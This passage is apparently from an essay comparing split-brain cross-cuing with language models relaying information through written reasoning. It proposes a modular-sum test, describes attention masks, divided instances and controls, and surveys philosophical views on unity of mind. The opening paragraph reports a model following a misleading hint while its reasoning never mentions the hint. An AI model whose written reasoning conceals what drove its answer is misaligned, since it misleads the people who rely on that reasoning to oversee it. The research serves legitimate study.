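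They also moved reasoning from one prompt to another. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The researchers selected 40 cases in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first part of the old reasoning and let the model finish 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they supplied more of the old reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. Because the hint was gone and the cache was recomputed, only the wording of the old reasoning could have carried the hint's influence, although no sentence in it mentioned the hint.

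## A test that separates joint access from relay

Editing a model's written steps can show that its answer follows the text, but not that the model needed the text. To show that it needed the text, researchers have to control whether the answering process can reach both contents directly and whether it can use anything written down. No published study seems to have controlled both with a single task. The test described here combines parts of several studies, and its predicted scores come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

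### The modular sum

The experimenter picks two digits, A and B, independently and at random from 0 to 7 and puts each in a separate source. The sources could be the two sides of a screen for a patient, or two notes in a prompt for a language model. The task is to add the digits, divide by 8 and give the remainder, written (A + B) mod 8. If A is 5 and B is 6, the total is 11 and the answer is 3. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) used longer sums of this kind to compare answers with and without written steps.

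Someone who knows only that A is 5 knows nothing about the answer. If B is 0 the answer is 5, if B is 1 it is 6, and so on through all eight possible answers. These are equally likely, so a guess will be right one time in eight, or 12.5%. The same is true for someone who knows only B, or neither digit. With an ordinary sum, knowing that one digit was 7 would show that the total was at least 7, but taking the remainder removes that hint.

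Even a model that has memorized all 64 possible sums needs both digits to pick the right one, so memorization doesn't invalidate the test. This is an advantage over questions like the one about Russ's spouse, where training can link the first item directly to the answer.

Now suppose that the answering process knows B and receives a message of k bits about A. Such a message has 2ᵏ forms, so the limit for a patient's cue (the number of forms divided by the number of possible items) becomes

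accuracy ≤ 2ᵏ / 8, for k up to 3.

One bit allows 25% accuracy, two bits 50% and three bits 100%. For example, the single bit "A is at least 4" leaves four candidates, so a guess is right a quarter of the time.

A long message can also carry no useful information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If each reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both will say 50%, whatever they have seen. In the modular sum, a process that knew only A would likewise give every answer a probability of 12.5%, whatever A was. To be useful, the message has to be about the digit rather than the answer.

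### Two ways to answer without joint access

A system could get the sum right without any process ever having both digits if the answer were the position of a dial. A patient's left hand could turn an eight-position dial 5 steps from 0 and the right hand could turn it 6 more, and the dial would stop at 3. The patient should therefore answer with one word or one key press, and the model with one token.

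Even a single token leaves another possibility. Separate parts of a model can each add to the scores of the candidate answers, as in the simplified model of Lin, Chen and Xu. To see how far such votes can get, take the four pairs in which each digit is 0 or 4. The correct answers are 0 for the pairs (0, 0) and (4, 4), and 4 for the pairs (0, 4) and (4, 0). Let a₀ be how strongly A = 0 favours the answer 0 over the answer 4, and define a₄, b₀ and b₄ in the same way. To get all four pairs right, the votes would have to satisfy

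a₀ + b₀ > 0 and a₄ + b₄ > 0, but a₀ + b₄ < 0 and a₄ + b₀ < 0.

Adding the first two conditions shows that a₀ + a₄ + b₀ + b₄ must be positive, and adding the last two shows that it must be negative, so separate votes get at least one of the four pairs wrong. All 64 pairs fall into 16 such groups, so separate votes can get at most 48 right, or 75%. They can get at least 56% right, because suitable votes give the correct answer for all 36 pairs whose ordinary sum is 7 or less. An immediate score above 75% is good evidence that something in the model combined the digits, while a score of 50% could have come from separate votes.

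### Dividing a model on purpose

The simplest way to block direct access is to run two instances of the same model with no shared cache. One instance sees A and may write a message. The other sees B and the message, and answers. This setup resembles a split-brain patient, but the separation is cleaner because the instances have no subcortical pathways connecting them and can't cue each other through facial movements. Any information about A in the answer must have come through the message.

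Chu and Shen built their experiments this way, mostly with two sizes of Qwen3.5. Some instances held the evidence, and a final instance read their messages and gave the answer. In most of the tasks, software withheld any message over a fixed number of tokens. In one task, two instances each held one bit of a code, and neither bit provided a clue without the other. The clue was whether their sum was odd or even, which is a modular sum with 2 in place of 8. Theirs is the published study most similar to this test, but the final instance could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so its successes do not show that it could combine the evidence immediately.

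Their results also show why researchers should keep the messages. When one instance had to tell another which table entry it needed, a small Gemma model left out the request in 32 of 50 exchanges. In another version, the larger Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries but picked the right one in only 22 of 25 cases. With more room for reasoning, it got all 25 right. A divided model can therefore fail because the sender left out the digit or because the reader did not use it, and researchers can tell which happened by checking the message.

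*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains why the undivided model is the right comparison. A message depends only on what its sender has, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context does. An undivided model's best possible score is therefore at least as high as a divided model's. If a real model scores higher when divided, the cause must be how it uses the information.

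An attention mask can divide a single run instead. Setting the attention score between two positions to minus infinity makes the attention weight zero, so no information passes directly from the earlier position to the later one. But masking A only from the answer position is not enough. If the prompt is "A is 5. B is 6. Answer:", attention can copy the 5 to the full stop after it in one layer, and from the full stop to the answer position in the next.

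*CASE* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) describes this kind of leak in a mask that gave answers access to the written reasoning but not to the question. The model had computed the hidden states at the reasoning positions while it still had access to the question, so those states could contain information about it. The paper accepts this because it counts anything stored at those positions as part of the reasoning. The leak would be a serious flaw in a test for relay through the wording, because the digit could reach the answer even if the text never mentioned it.

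Hiding A from every later position closes the leak. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) used a stricter mask in *All for One* to test how little exchange between positions a model needs for arithmetic. In the lower half of Llama 3 8B, they replaced each hidden state with its average over many problems that had the same token there, which removed information about the other numbers. In the layers above, every position except the last could read only itself and a marker at the start of the text. The last position could read the others in just two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions it had solved before these changes. Under this mask, no other position has read A, so hiding A from the last position leaves no indirect route to it.

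However, the same restrictions preserved only 31% of Llama's correct answers to problems of the form A − B + C. Researchers should therefore test a mask with both digits reachable before using it to block one of them. Otherwise, they could mistake damage to the arithmetic for a successful split in access to the digits.

### What each explanation predicts

Crossing the two conditions gives four versions of the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each explanation predicts, assuming that the system calculates without error and that any useful text can carry at least three bits. "Joint access" here means that the system combines the digits through internal paths and does not use text.

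| Both sources within direct reach? | Useful text? | Joint access | Relay | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |
| No | No | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| No | Yes | 12.5 | 100 | 12.5 |

An ordinary test of a model with written reasoning corresponds to the second row, where joint access and relay predict the same score. The first row distinguishes them because they predict different scores there. The third row should give 12.5% for any system, so a higher score indicates a leak. The fourth row shows whether the system can pass a digit through text at all.

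A capable model may well score 100% in every row except the third. Such a model would have joint access and could also relay a digit when necessary, just as a person with an intact corpus callosum can also read a note.

Plain digits may make the first row too easy, because they are already written in the prompt and attention can fetch both in the same layer. A model is more likely to need a relay when it must first work out each digit, because the result may form in too late a layer for the addition to use it. The experimenter could write "31 − 26" in one note and "44 − 38" in the other. The experimenter should then ask for each digit separately first, since a model that cannot work out 5 from "31 − 26" would fail for a reason unrelated to combining the digits.

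Scores between the predictions need more care. If a model combines the digits on a fraction p of trials and guesses on the rest, its score will be

s = p + (1 − p) / 8.

A score of 60% would then mean that the model combined the digits on about 54% of trials. But 60% is below the limit for separate votes, so it would not establish joint access without further evidence, such as the effect of swapping one of the digits inside the model.

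### Controls

Each control has a counterpart for split-brain patients, and researchers have already used several of these.

| Control | Language model | Split-brain patient |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Switch reasoning off and accept one token | Time the answer or set a deadline |
| Prescribed unrelated text | Insert the same text on every trial | Have the patient recite a fixed verse |
| Cap on useful text | Permit only two, four or eight messages | Permit only a few gestures, or use more numbers |
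| Replay of the text | Give the text alone to a new instance | Show a film of the patient to someone else |
| Both digits in one source | Put them in one note, or give both to one instance | Flash both on the same side |

To get immediate answers, Baherwani and colleagues switched off reasoning in the software and wrote "Answer:" at the start of the model's response. Brauer and colleagues started Kimi K2.5's responses with an empty reasoning block, so that the model treated its reasoning as finished.

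Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, found that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, partly because the added tokens allow more hidden computation. A higher score after the model writes out its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a relay. The experimenter also needs a version of the test that replaces the reasoning with unrelated text of about the same length. If the score rises as much with that text, the improvement did not depend on the wording of the model's reasoning.

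Some unrelated text can itself lower accuracy. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B lists of animals, fruits or colours before a multiplication, its accuracy fell almost to zero because it wrote at length instead of using the short answer format. The same text should therefore also appear in the version with both digits in one source, to reveal any such harm. Supplying the text is also better than having the model write it, because Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler as instructed on only 71% of attempts, and the trials on which a model complies may not be typical.

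A cap has to limit the number of possible messages and not just their length, since one freely chosen token can carry far more than three bits. The experimenter could allow only "X" or "Y" and tell the model to write "X" for digits below 4 and "Y" for the rest. Relay through this message cannot exceed 25% accuracy. Four permitted messages raise the limit to 50%, and eight raise it to 100%. If an undivided model depended on the text, its accuracy should rise with these limits, while a model with joint access should score near 100% at all of them. If a divided model exceeded the limit, information would be leaking. All the messages must have the same length, so that length cannot act as a code.

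The replay tests whether the wording of the reasoning contained the digit. Suppose an undivided model sees 5 and 6, writes some reasoning and answers 3. The experimenter copies the reasoning, stopping before the total or the original B appears, and gives it to a new instance with a different B, such as 1. If the text conveyed the 5, the new instance should answer 6. The experimenter changes B so that the new instance can't succeed by copying the original answer from the text. Success shows that the text was sufficient, but not that the first instance used it. To test that, the experimenter would have to edit the text during the original run.

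Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they removed the question and had Llama 3.1 8B answer from its reasoning and the answer options. On two sets of school science questions, its accuracy was only about one point lower than with their mask. They prefer the mask because it preserves the original hidden states. The replay is better for this test because it removes any information that is in those states but not in the words.

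Finally, putting both digits in one source distinguishes a failure to combine them from a failure to calculate. If a model cannot answer "5 and 6" immediately when both digits are in one sentence, its failure with two notes is weak evidence about access. Balesni and colleagues similarly put two invented facts in one document and found that a model could then sometimes answer immediately. Chu and Shen gave all the evidence to a single instance, and they cite a larger example, HiddenBench. Across 15 models, groups that had to pool their information got 30.1% of decisions right, while a single agent with the same information got 80.7%, so the difficulty of the decisions does not explain most of the groups' errors.

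Eight digits may be too few when testing a patient. Volz and colleagues warn that researchers must rule out cross-cuing whenever a patient chooses from a limited set, and LB's silent counting could have found any of these digits. The numbers could instead run from 0 to 99, with the remainder after division by 100 as the answer. A three-bit cue would then allow only 8% accuracy. A patient who counted at 150 milliseconds per step would need almost 15 seconds to reach 99, so a deadline could cut the count short.

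### Reasoning that the provider hides

The first row of the table depends on knowing that the model wrote nothing useful, and some companies no longer let users ensure this. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can switch off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5, and in Claude Opus 5 except at the highest effort settings. Trying to switch it off in Claude Fable 5 returns an error. In Fable 5.2, reasoning is always available, and the model decides whether to use it. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Fable 5's responses omit the reasoning text by default, though users can request a summary.

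A model with hidden reasoning might generate hundreds of tokens before its only visible output, "3". If one of those hidden tokens was "5", the answer could have depended on a relay that the experimenter never saw. A summary of the reasoning would not rule this out, because it might omit the "5".

A reasoning budget cannot act as the cap either, because Anthropic's *Extended thinking* sets the minimum at 1,024 tokens and describes the budget as a target that the model may not follow exactly. The limit on total output is strict and includes the reasoning. If a provider accepts a limit of one token, a model that used it for reasoning would have none left for the answer. This is a useful check, but it relies on the provider applying the limit as described. Models with public weights are safer for this test, because researchers can run them on their own machines and see every token.

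### How many trials

There are only 64 pairs of digits, so an experimenter can use them all. With 16 differently worded prompts for each pair, the test has 1,024 trials. If a model is guessing, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.125 × 0.875 / 1,024) ≈ 0.020,

or two percentage points. Scores from a guessing model should therefore usually fall between 10.5% and 14.5%, far from the 25% that one bit would allow. Baherwani and colleagues used a similar number, giving each model the same 1,000 problems with and without filler so that they could compare its answers problem by problem.

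This calculation assumes the trials are independent, which they may not be. Suppose a model answers all 64 pairs correctly with 12 of the wordings and none with the other four. Its score is 75%, and the formula gives a margin of under three points. But the model has shown only that it can handle 12 of the 16 wordings. If we treat each wording as one observation, the margin is about 24 points. Running the same prompts again would not help, because a model set to choose the most likely token each time should repeat its answers.

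### Measuring the error rate afresh

van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, shows how much this kind of choice can matter when researchers move a test from brains to language models. He studied a test of whether responses to a faint stimulus vary smoothly or fall into two distinct states, which one theory treats as a sign that information has become available for report. The original experiment varied the loudness of a vowel in noise and recorded brain activity. In the version for language models, the stimulus is a text with more or fewer clues to an unnamed concept, and the response is a number computed from the model's hidden states.

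To find out how often the test would be wrong, van Rooyen simulated data with known answers. With the statistical models from the human test, it wrongly found two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets that varied smoothly. Those models assume that every item needs the same stimulus strength to produce a response. But some concepts need more clues than others, so at a given number of clues some have crossed their threshold and others have not, and the mixture looks like two states. Where the thresholds varied most, the test was wrong in 651 of 1,000 datasets. A version he adapted to language models made no such error and detected two states in 599 of the 600 datasets that had them, although these were easy cases. Its margins of error were still too narrow in half of the settings where the data varied smoothly.

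He argues that researchers have to reconsider five choices after such a move: which statistical models to compare, how to fit them, what counts as one independent observation, what the margin of error describes, and which results lead to which verdict. In the human study, each participant was one observation, and brain activity varied from trial to trial on its own. A model with fixed weights has no such variation, so the variation has to come from the stimuli. He counted each concept as one observation, and in the modular-sum test each wording would count as one.

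Van Rooyen's method applies to tests that compare statistical models of a varying response, which the modular-sum test does not do. But the modular-sum test can also give wrong verdicts, and researchers could measure how often by applying it to systems they had built to work in a known way. They would first need a fixed rule for reaching a verdict. For example, they could report a relay if a model scores above 75% when it has useful text and also when one source contains both digits, but no better than chance when the digits are in two sources and it has no useful text. A divided model can serve as the known relay if the software presents it as a single system and lets its two instances exchange messages only when the test permits text. A small model trained to add two numbers immediately can serve as the system with joint access.

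If the rule gives no wrong verdict in R independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/R).

The limit is about 3% for 100 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. It holds only for systems and prompts like those in the runs. A rule that works on a divided Qwen model might still fail on a looped model, which can return a result to its lower layers without writing it.

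## Whether a relay through outputs can itself be joint access

The modular-sum test treats joint access and relay as rival explanations of a correct answer. This assumes that a path through the outside world can't be one of the system's own internal paths, which some philosophers reject.

Once the left hemisphere has seen the 7 that the left hand traced, it clearly has joint access to both digits, just as a person would after reading the missing digit in a note. It is harder to say whether the patient as a whole has joint access. The two hemispheres and the movements that link them might form one process that has both digits, or they might be two processes, one of which has passed its digit to the other.

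### A person who has always relied on outside signals

Hurley, the philosopher who took up Sergent's number results, asked how to tell communication between two units of consciousness from activity within one. One of her arguments concerns people born without a corpus callosum, who do about as well as anyone else on split-brain tests, probably because their brains have other connections between the hemispheres. Hurley imagined someone who also lacked these other connections and had passed information between the hemispheres since birth by means outside the brain, perhaps by small turns of the head that show both hemispheres the same things. In everyday life, this person is as well coordinated as anyone else.

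Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, sets out her reasoning before rejecting it. Outside channels that a person has used since birth could be as firmly built in as nerve fibres. Preventing the person from using them would be like anaesthetizing a normal callosum, and nobody would take the effects of the anaesthetic as proof that the patient had always had two minds.

The argument relies on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state or process is what it does. If the callosum unites the hemispheres by passing information, anything else that passes the information in the same way should unite them too. According to *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?*, Hurley and the philosopher Alva Noë also argued more broadly that the physical basis of a perception can extend beyond the brain into the body and surroundings. *Hurley’s Transcendental Enactivism* connects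 this part of her work with the feedback between sensing and moving.

She thought that a cue becomes part of a single system only when the patient makes it automatically and without noticing, and she did not claim that any real patient had reached this point. A patient who deliberately tilts his head to inform the other hemisphere is, on her view, like two agents working together.

Hurley also proposed testing Sergent's patients by asking them two questions at the same time: which digit was higher, and whether the digits were the same. They would answer one by pressing a button and the other by speaking. If they learned to give consistent answers, they might have achieved a kind of "adaptive unification", but consistency alone would not show this, because two people who confer also learn to agree.

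### Downey's learned skill

In *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, Downey (2017) argues that some patients have done what Hurley only imagined. He calls their skill "constitutive-cross-cueing" because he thinks the movements are part of the patient's perception and not only a cause of it. He defines consciousness by access, so a content is conscious if it guides action, affects thought and is available for report. On this definition, he thinks practised cuing gives a patient one centre of access where there had been two.

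The account offers a solution to the old puzzle of why patients seem almost normal at home but divided in the laboratory. The philosophers Charles Marks and Michael Tye proposed that a patient's consciousness is unified in daily life and splits only during experiments. Thomas Nagel and Tim Bayne objected that nothing in the brain changes when the patient sits at the screen, so it is hard to see what could split the patient's consciousness. Downey answers that the experiment removes the outside link, which has much the same effect as a second, temporary operation.

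To explain how patients acquire the skill, Downey uses Hubert Dreyfus's five stages of learning, which run from deliberately following rules to acting without thought. He places a patient at each stage, relying mostly on observations by the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen:

| Stage | Patient | What the patient did |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | NG | Pointed her chin at her choice before her hand moved, and stopped when asked |
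| Advanced beginner | RM, four months after surgery | Held a watch to his left ear and called it a pencil, but named an ashtray once he had struck the table with it |
| Competent | JW | Drew one picture from two words, with the hemispheres taking turns |
| Proficient | LB | Formed a triangle with his hands after seeing a tree on the left, and said "teepee" |
| Expert | CC, eight years after surgery | Used slight cues to identify familiar objects, apparently without meaning to |

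Downey acknowledges that his use of these examples is speculative. They come from different people, so they do not show anyone moving from one stage to the next. He considers CC an expert partly because CC had a verbal IQ of 65, which Downey thinks makes deliberate cuing unlikely. However, CC's cues sometimes led CC to a related answer that was wrong.

LB's answer, "teepee," is evidence against a unified perception. The process that spoke seems to have had information about a triangle but not about a tree. Someone with an intact callosum who sees a tree does not have to infer what it is from the shape of their own hands. LB's mistake is the kind we would expect from someone interpreting another person's gesture. Downey could reply that LB had not yet mastered the skill, but then his account needs a patient whose cues no longer cause such mistakes.

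Downey thinks Pinto's findings support his view, because DDC and DDV had had years to practise cross-cuing. Pinto's team had cited Baynes and colleagues for the claim that cues carry too little information, but Downey points out that the same paper describes JW as steadily improving. He also sees no reason in principle why an outside link should be slower than the callosum. But movements take time to make and sense, and LB's silent counting slowed him by several hundred milliseconds. More seriously for Downey, DDC could not compare two shapes that appeared on opposite sides at once. If consciousness depends on what a patient can use, as Downey holds, DDC's consciousness was not fully unified.

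Downey uses his account to predict that cuing will require less brain activity as it becomes automatic, which is what other researchers found when people practised a different motor skill. He suggests testing this in patients who cue themselves by touch, because patients have to keep their heads still in a scanner. He also expects patients' head and eye movements to change noticeably in the period after surgery, which a mobile eye-tracker could record. He accepts that his account would fail if the theories of perception and skill behind it proved wrong.

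The scans and eye-tracking could show that patients learn to cue themselves and that practice makes the cuing automatic. But this would not show that the cues belong to a single mind, because two minds can also learn to respond to each other with less effort, as two musicians do when they rehearse a duet.

### Schechter's two thinkers

In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient consists of two thinkers, whom she calls R and L. R is the whole person minus the left hemisphere, and L is the whole person minus the right, so they share most of a body. She describes a patient who has seen "CAT" on the left and traces the letters with his left hand on the back of his right, where the left hemisphere can feel them.

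Her main reason is a distinction between direct and indirect interaction, which she explains in The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, a series of posts about the book. If she believes her hairbrush is under the bed, the belief may lead her to see it there, but only indirectly, through the action of going to look. Seeing the hairbrush, by contrast, directly leads her to believe it is there, without her having to do anything.

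Schechter argues that direct effects like this make one state a perception and another a belief. If beliefs directly caused perceptions as often as perceptions caused beliefs, the two words would no longer refer to different things. After the operation, what the right hemisphere sees can directly affect what it believes, but it affects the left hemisphere's beliefs mainly through behaviour. Thinking therefore goes on within R and within L much more than between them. *The Subject in Neuropsychology* (2015) adds that two people's minds also affect each other through behaviour and sensation.

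Indirect interaction alone can't show that there are two thinkers, because only one person is looking for the hairbrush. Schechter therefore adds that each part must be complete enough to think alone. R and L meet this condition, since people who have lost a whole hemisphere to surgery can still perceive, want and decide.

In the comments, the philosopher Luke Roelofs asked about thinking that passes through the body, such as when people talk to themselves or recognize an emotion from a change in their own face. Schechter replied that even if every emotion involved such a loop, it would not follow that every emotional person was two thinkers, because a visual system that could only see, for example, would not be a thinker.

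A direct link does not guarantee a single thinker either. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains are joined at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Tatiana reportedly disliked ketchup and tried to scrape it off her tongue when only Krista was eating it. Schechter still counts two thinkers, because the taste became part of two different psychologies.

Schechter's book also asks who the agent is when a patient cues himself. She thinks that describing the patient as gradually drawing information out of his own mind leaves out half of what happens, because the information was already present to another consciousness. On her view, R already knew the word while L was still working it out from the letters.

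R may be trying to answer the experimenter rather than to inform L, with L picking up the letters as a side effect. Schechter notes on The Brains Blog that neither thinker seems to recognize that the other exists. This is one way R and L differ from two people who confer, and Schechter concludes that they are two thinkers but parts of one person.

She thinks the claim is true of JW and LB but perhaps not of NG, whose hemispheres have always seemed less independent. Downey ranks NG lowest in cuing skill, so if both are right, a patient can be comparatively unified without being good at cuing. NG's unity would then have to come from something else, such as pathways below the cortex.

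### Two people passing notes

Ann sees a 5 and Ben, in another room, sees a 6. Ann writes "5" on a note and pushes it under the door. Ben reads it and gives the modular sum, 3. Ben now has joint access to the digits, but Ann still has only her own, and nobody would say that Ann and Ben have become one subject.

Lockwood uses a similar case against Hurley. He argues that if outside channels could unite two hemispheres, they should also be able to unite, at least partly, conjoined twins joined close to the head. He finds this absurd, though he admits that someone else might accept it. Downey leaves the possibility open. He discusses Shivanath and Sharam, conjoined twins who coordinate washing and dressing, and says that they would have to cue each other as hemispheres do before anyone could conclude that they share a perception. He also considers that two brains may be too far apart to coordinate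 closely enough.

Better notes would not make Ann and Ben one subject, because Ann would still be informing Ben even if her notes were fast and always right. Faster notes would let Ben answer sooner and could get him both digits by the time he needs them. If the notes were also more reliable, he would have more reason to trust them and would answer correctly more often.

Capacity matters more, because it limits which questions Ben can answer. If Ann writes only "at least 4", he can't reliably add the digits. If she writes "5", he can add or multiply them, but he can't say whether both were printed in the same colour. Someone who has seen both digits can answer all of these questions without knowing in advance which one is coming, whereas Ann has to guess what Ben will need. A relay therefore gives joint access only to what the message conveys, and an experimenter can reveal this limit by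 choosing the question after the message has been sent.

A live video of everything Ann sees would remove this limit for Ben, and a second video would do the same for Ann. The pair might then pass any test that one person could pass. But they could still disagree about what to do, and each could act on their own decision. Schechter treats this independence in deciding as a mark of two agents, and she thinks R and L have it even though they share a body.

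Having the same kind of mechanism would not make the writer and the reader one thinker either. Schechter argues that R and L could be exactly alike and still be two thinkers, because what matters is how their states interact. The same applies to two copies of a language model that exchange messages. The case is different if one continuing system both writes and reads the note. A person who writes down a phone number and looks at it a minute later has used an outside record but is still one thinker.

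### Unified experience without joint access

The arguments so far connect the unity of a mind with how its parts exchange information, but some philosophers separate the two. In *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, Lövgren (2025) calls two experiences access unified if the person has joint access to their contents, and phenomenally unified if the person has a wider experience that includes both, such as a single experience of hearing typing and seeing letters appear.

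In an experiment by Sperry, a patient saw "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. She said she had seen "ring", and her left hand picked out a key, although a key ring was among the objects. Bayne and David Chalmers hold that a failure like this is compatible with a unified experience. Torin Alter suggests that the operation may damage the mechanisms of access without damaging those of experience. If so, the patient might experience both words together but be unable to combine them in an answer. Cuing could then restore some of her access, but her experience would have been unified without it.

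Lövgren disagrees, arguing that if a person can't use two contents together, the best explanation is usually that she doesn't experience them together. He accepts that people can experience something without accessing it, as when someone absorbed in a conversation suddenly realizes that a drill has been running for some time. But that person can start attending to the drill, whereas the patient couldn't combine the words even when the task required it. This difference makes his explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the other one. His conclusion also assumes that the patient is one subject, because if the patient is two, no single subject has a divided experience.

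### A model that reads its own steps

Written reasoning resembles note-passing in that a result leaves the model as a word and returns as input. The other similarities are weaker:

| | Ann and Ben | Two copies of a model | One model writing its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes besides the message? | Nothing | Nothing | Cached values from earlier positions |
| What writes and reads? | Two people | Two runs of the same weights | One run of the same weights |
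| Does every output return as input? | No | Only to the copy that wrote it | Yes |
| Could each side answer alone? | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last column, the two sides are the upper layers, where a result forms too late, and the lower layers, which need it for the next step. Neither set works as a model on its own. Successive forward passes are another candidate for the two sides, since a single pass can produce an answer. But they are more like one person at two moments than two people at once, and the later pass can read much of what the earlier one stored.

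The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss this loop in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on Anthropic's workspace experiments. They developed the theory that a content becomes conscious when a network in the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. The brain keeps such a content active through circuits that feed back on themselves. They point out that a transformer does not sustain activity this way and only reacts to its input. But they think this difference is reduced because successive layers can carry out successive steps, and because a model that keeps producing text has a "dynamic loop" connecting its present contents with what it has written and will write.

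They also say that all past tokens are "equally and jointly available" to the model's attention, however far back they are. This does not apply to a digit that has formed only in the top layer, because the loop can return it to the lower layers only as a written word.

Preliminary results in the commentary suggest that the hidden workspace contents help Claude connect distant parts of a text. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that "river" always followed "violin" after some unrelated words. Removing these contents made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the two words were far apart, but not when they were adjacent. The first word was in the text throughout, so a written record was apparently not enough for the model to use it.

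Suppose a model is at chance on the modular sum when it must answer immediately and gets every answer right once it can write its steps. It can also do the sum immediately when both digits are in one sentence. What the philosophers would conclude depends on what they think unites a mind:

- Hurley's argument favours counting the text as part of one system. The model resembles her imagined person, because it has depended on the outside loop from the start and every token returns automatically. An immediate-answer test would then show what happens when someone blocks one of the system's own connections. Downey's version is harder to apply, since it concerns skills of moving and perceiving.
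- Schechter's distinction makes the written step an indirect interaction, if writing a token counts as an action. But it would not make the model two thinkers, because the upper and lower layers could not think separately. The relay would be more like looking for a hairbrush than like passing a note. Two copies of the model would come closer to being two thinkers, if models think at all.
- Lockwood rejects functionalism and looks for the unity of consciousness in its physical basis. Neither the failure nor the success would tell him much about whether the model had a unified consciousness.
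- Bayne and Chalmers could say that the failure shows a limit on access and leaves open whether the model has any experience, unified or not.

All four could agree that no process in the model could use both digits to calculate the sum until the model wrote the first digit. They disagree about whether that text is part of the system that had to combine the digits.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest making a model more like a split-brain patient by partitioning it, and wonder whether it could then host two workspaces that occasionally disagree. Researchers could try this by masking attention so that each half of a model receives a different digit, reading the hidden contents of each half, and asking both the same question. They could then let the halves exchange text. If each half began to use the other's digit only after reading about it, the text would have given both halves joint access. If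 the halves kept making different decisions with the same information, Schechter would have a reason to count two agents, even though both ran on the same weights.
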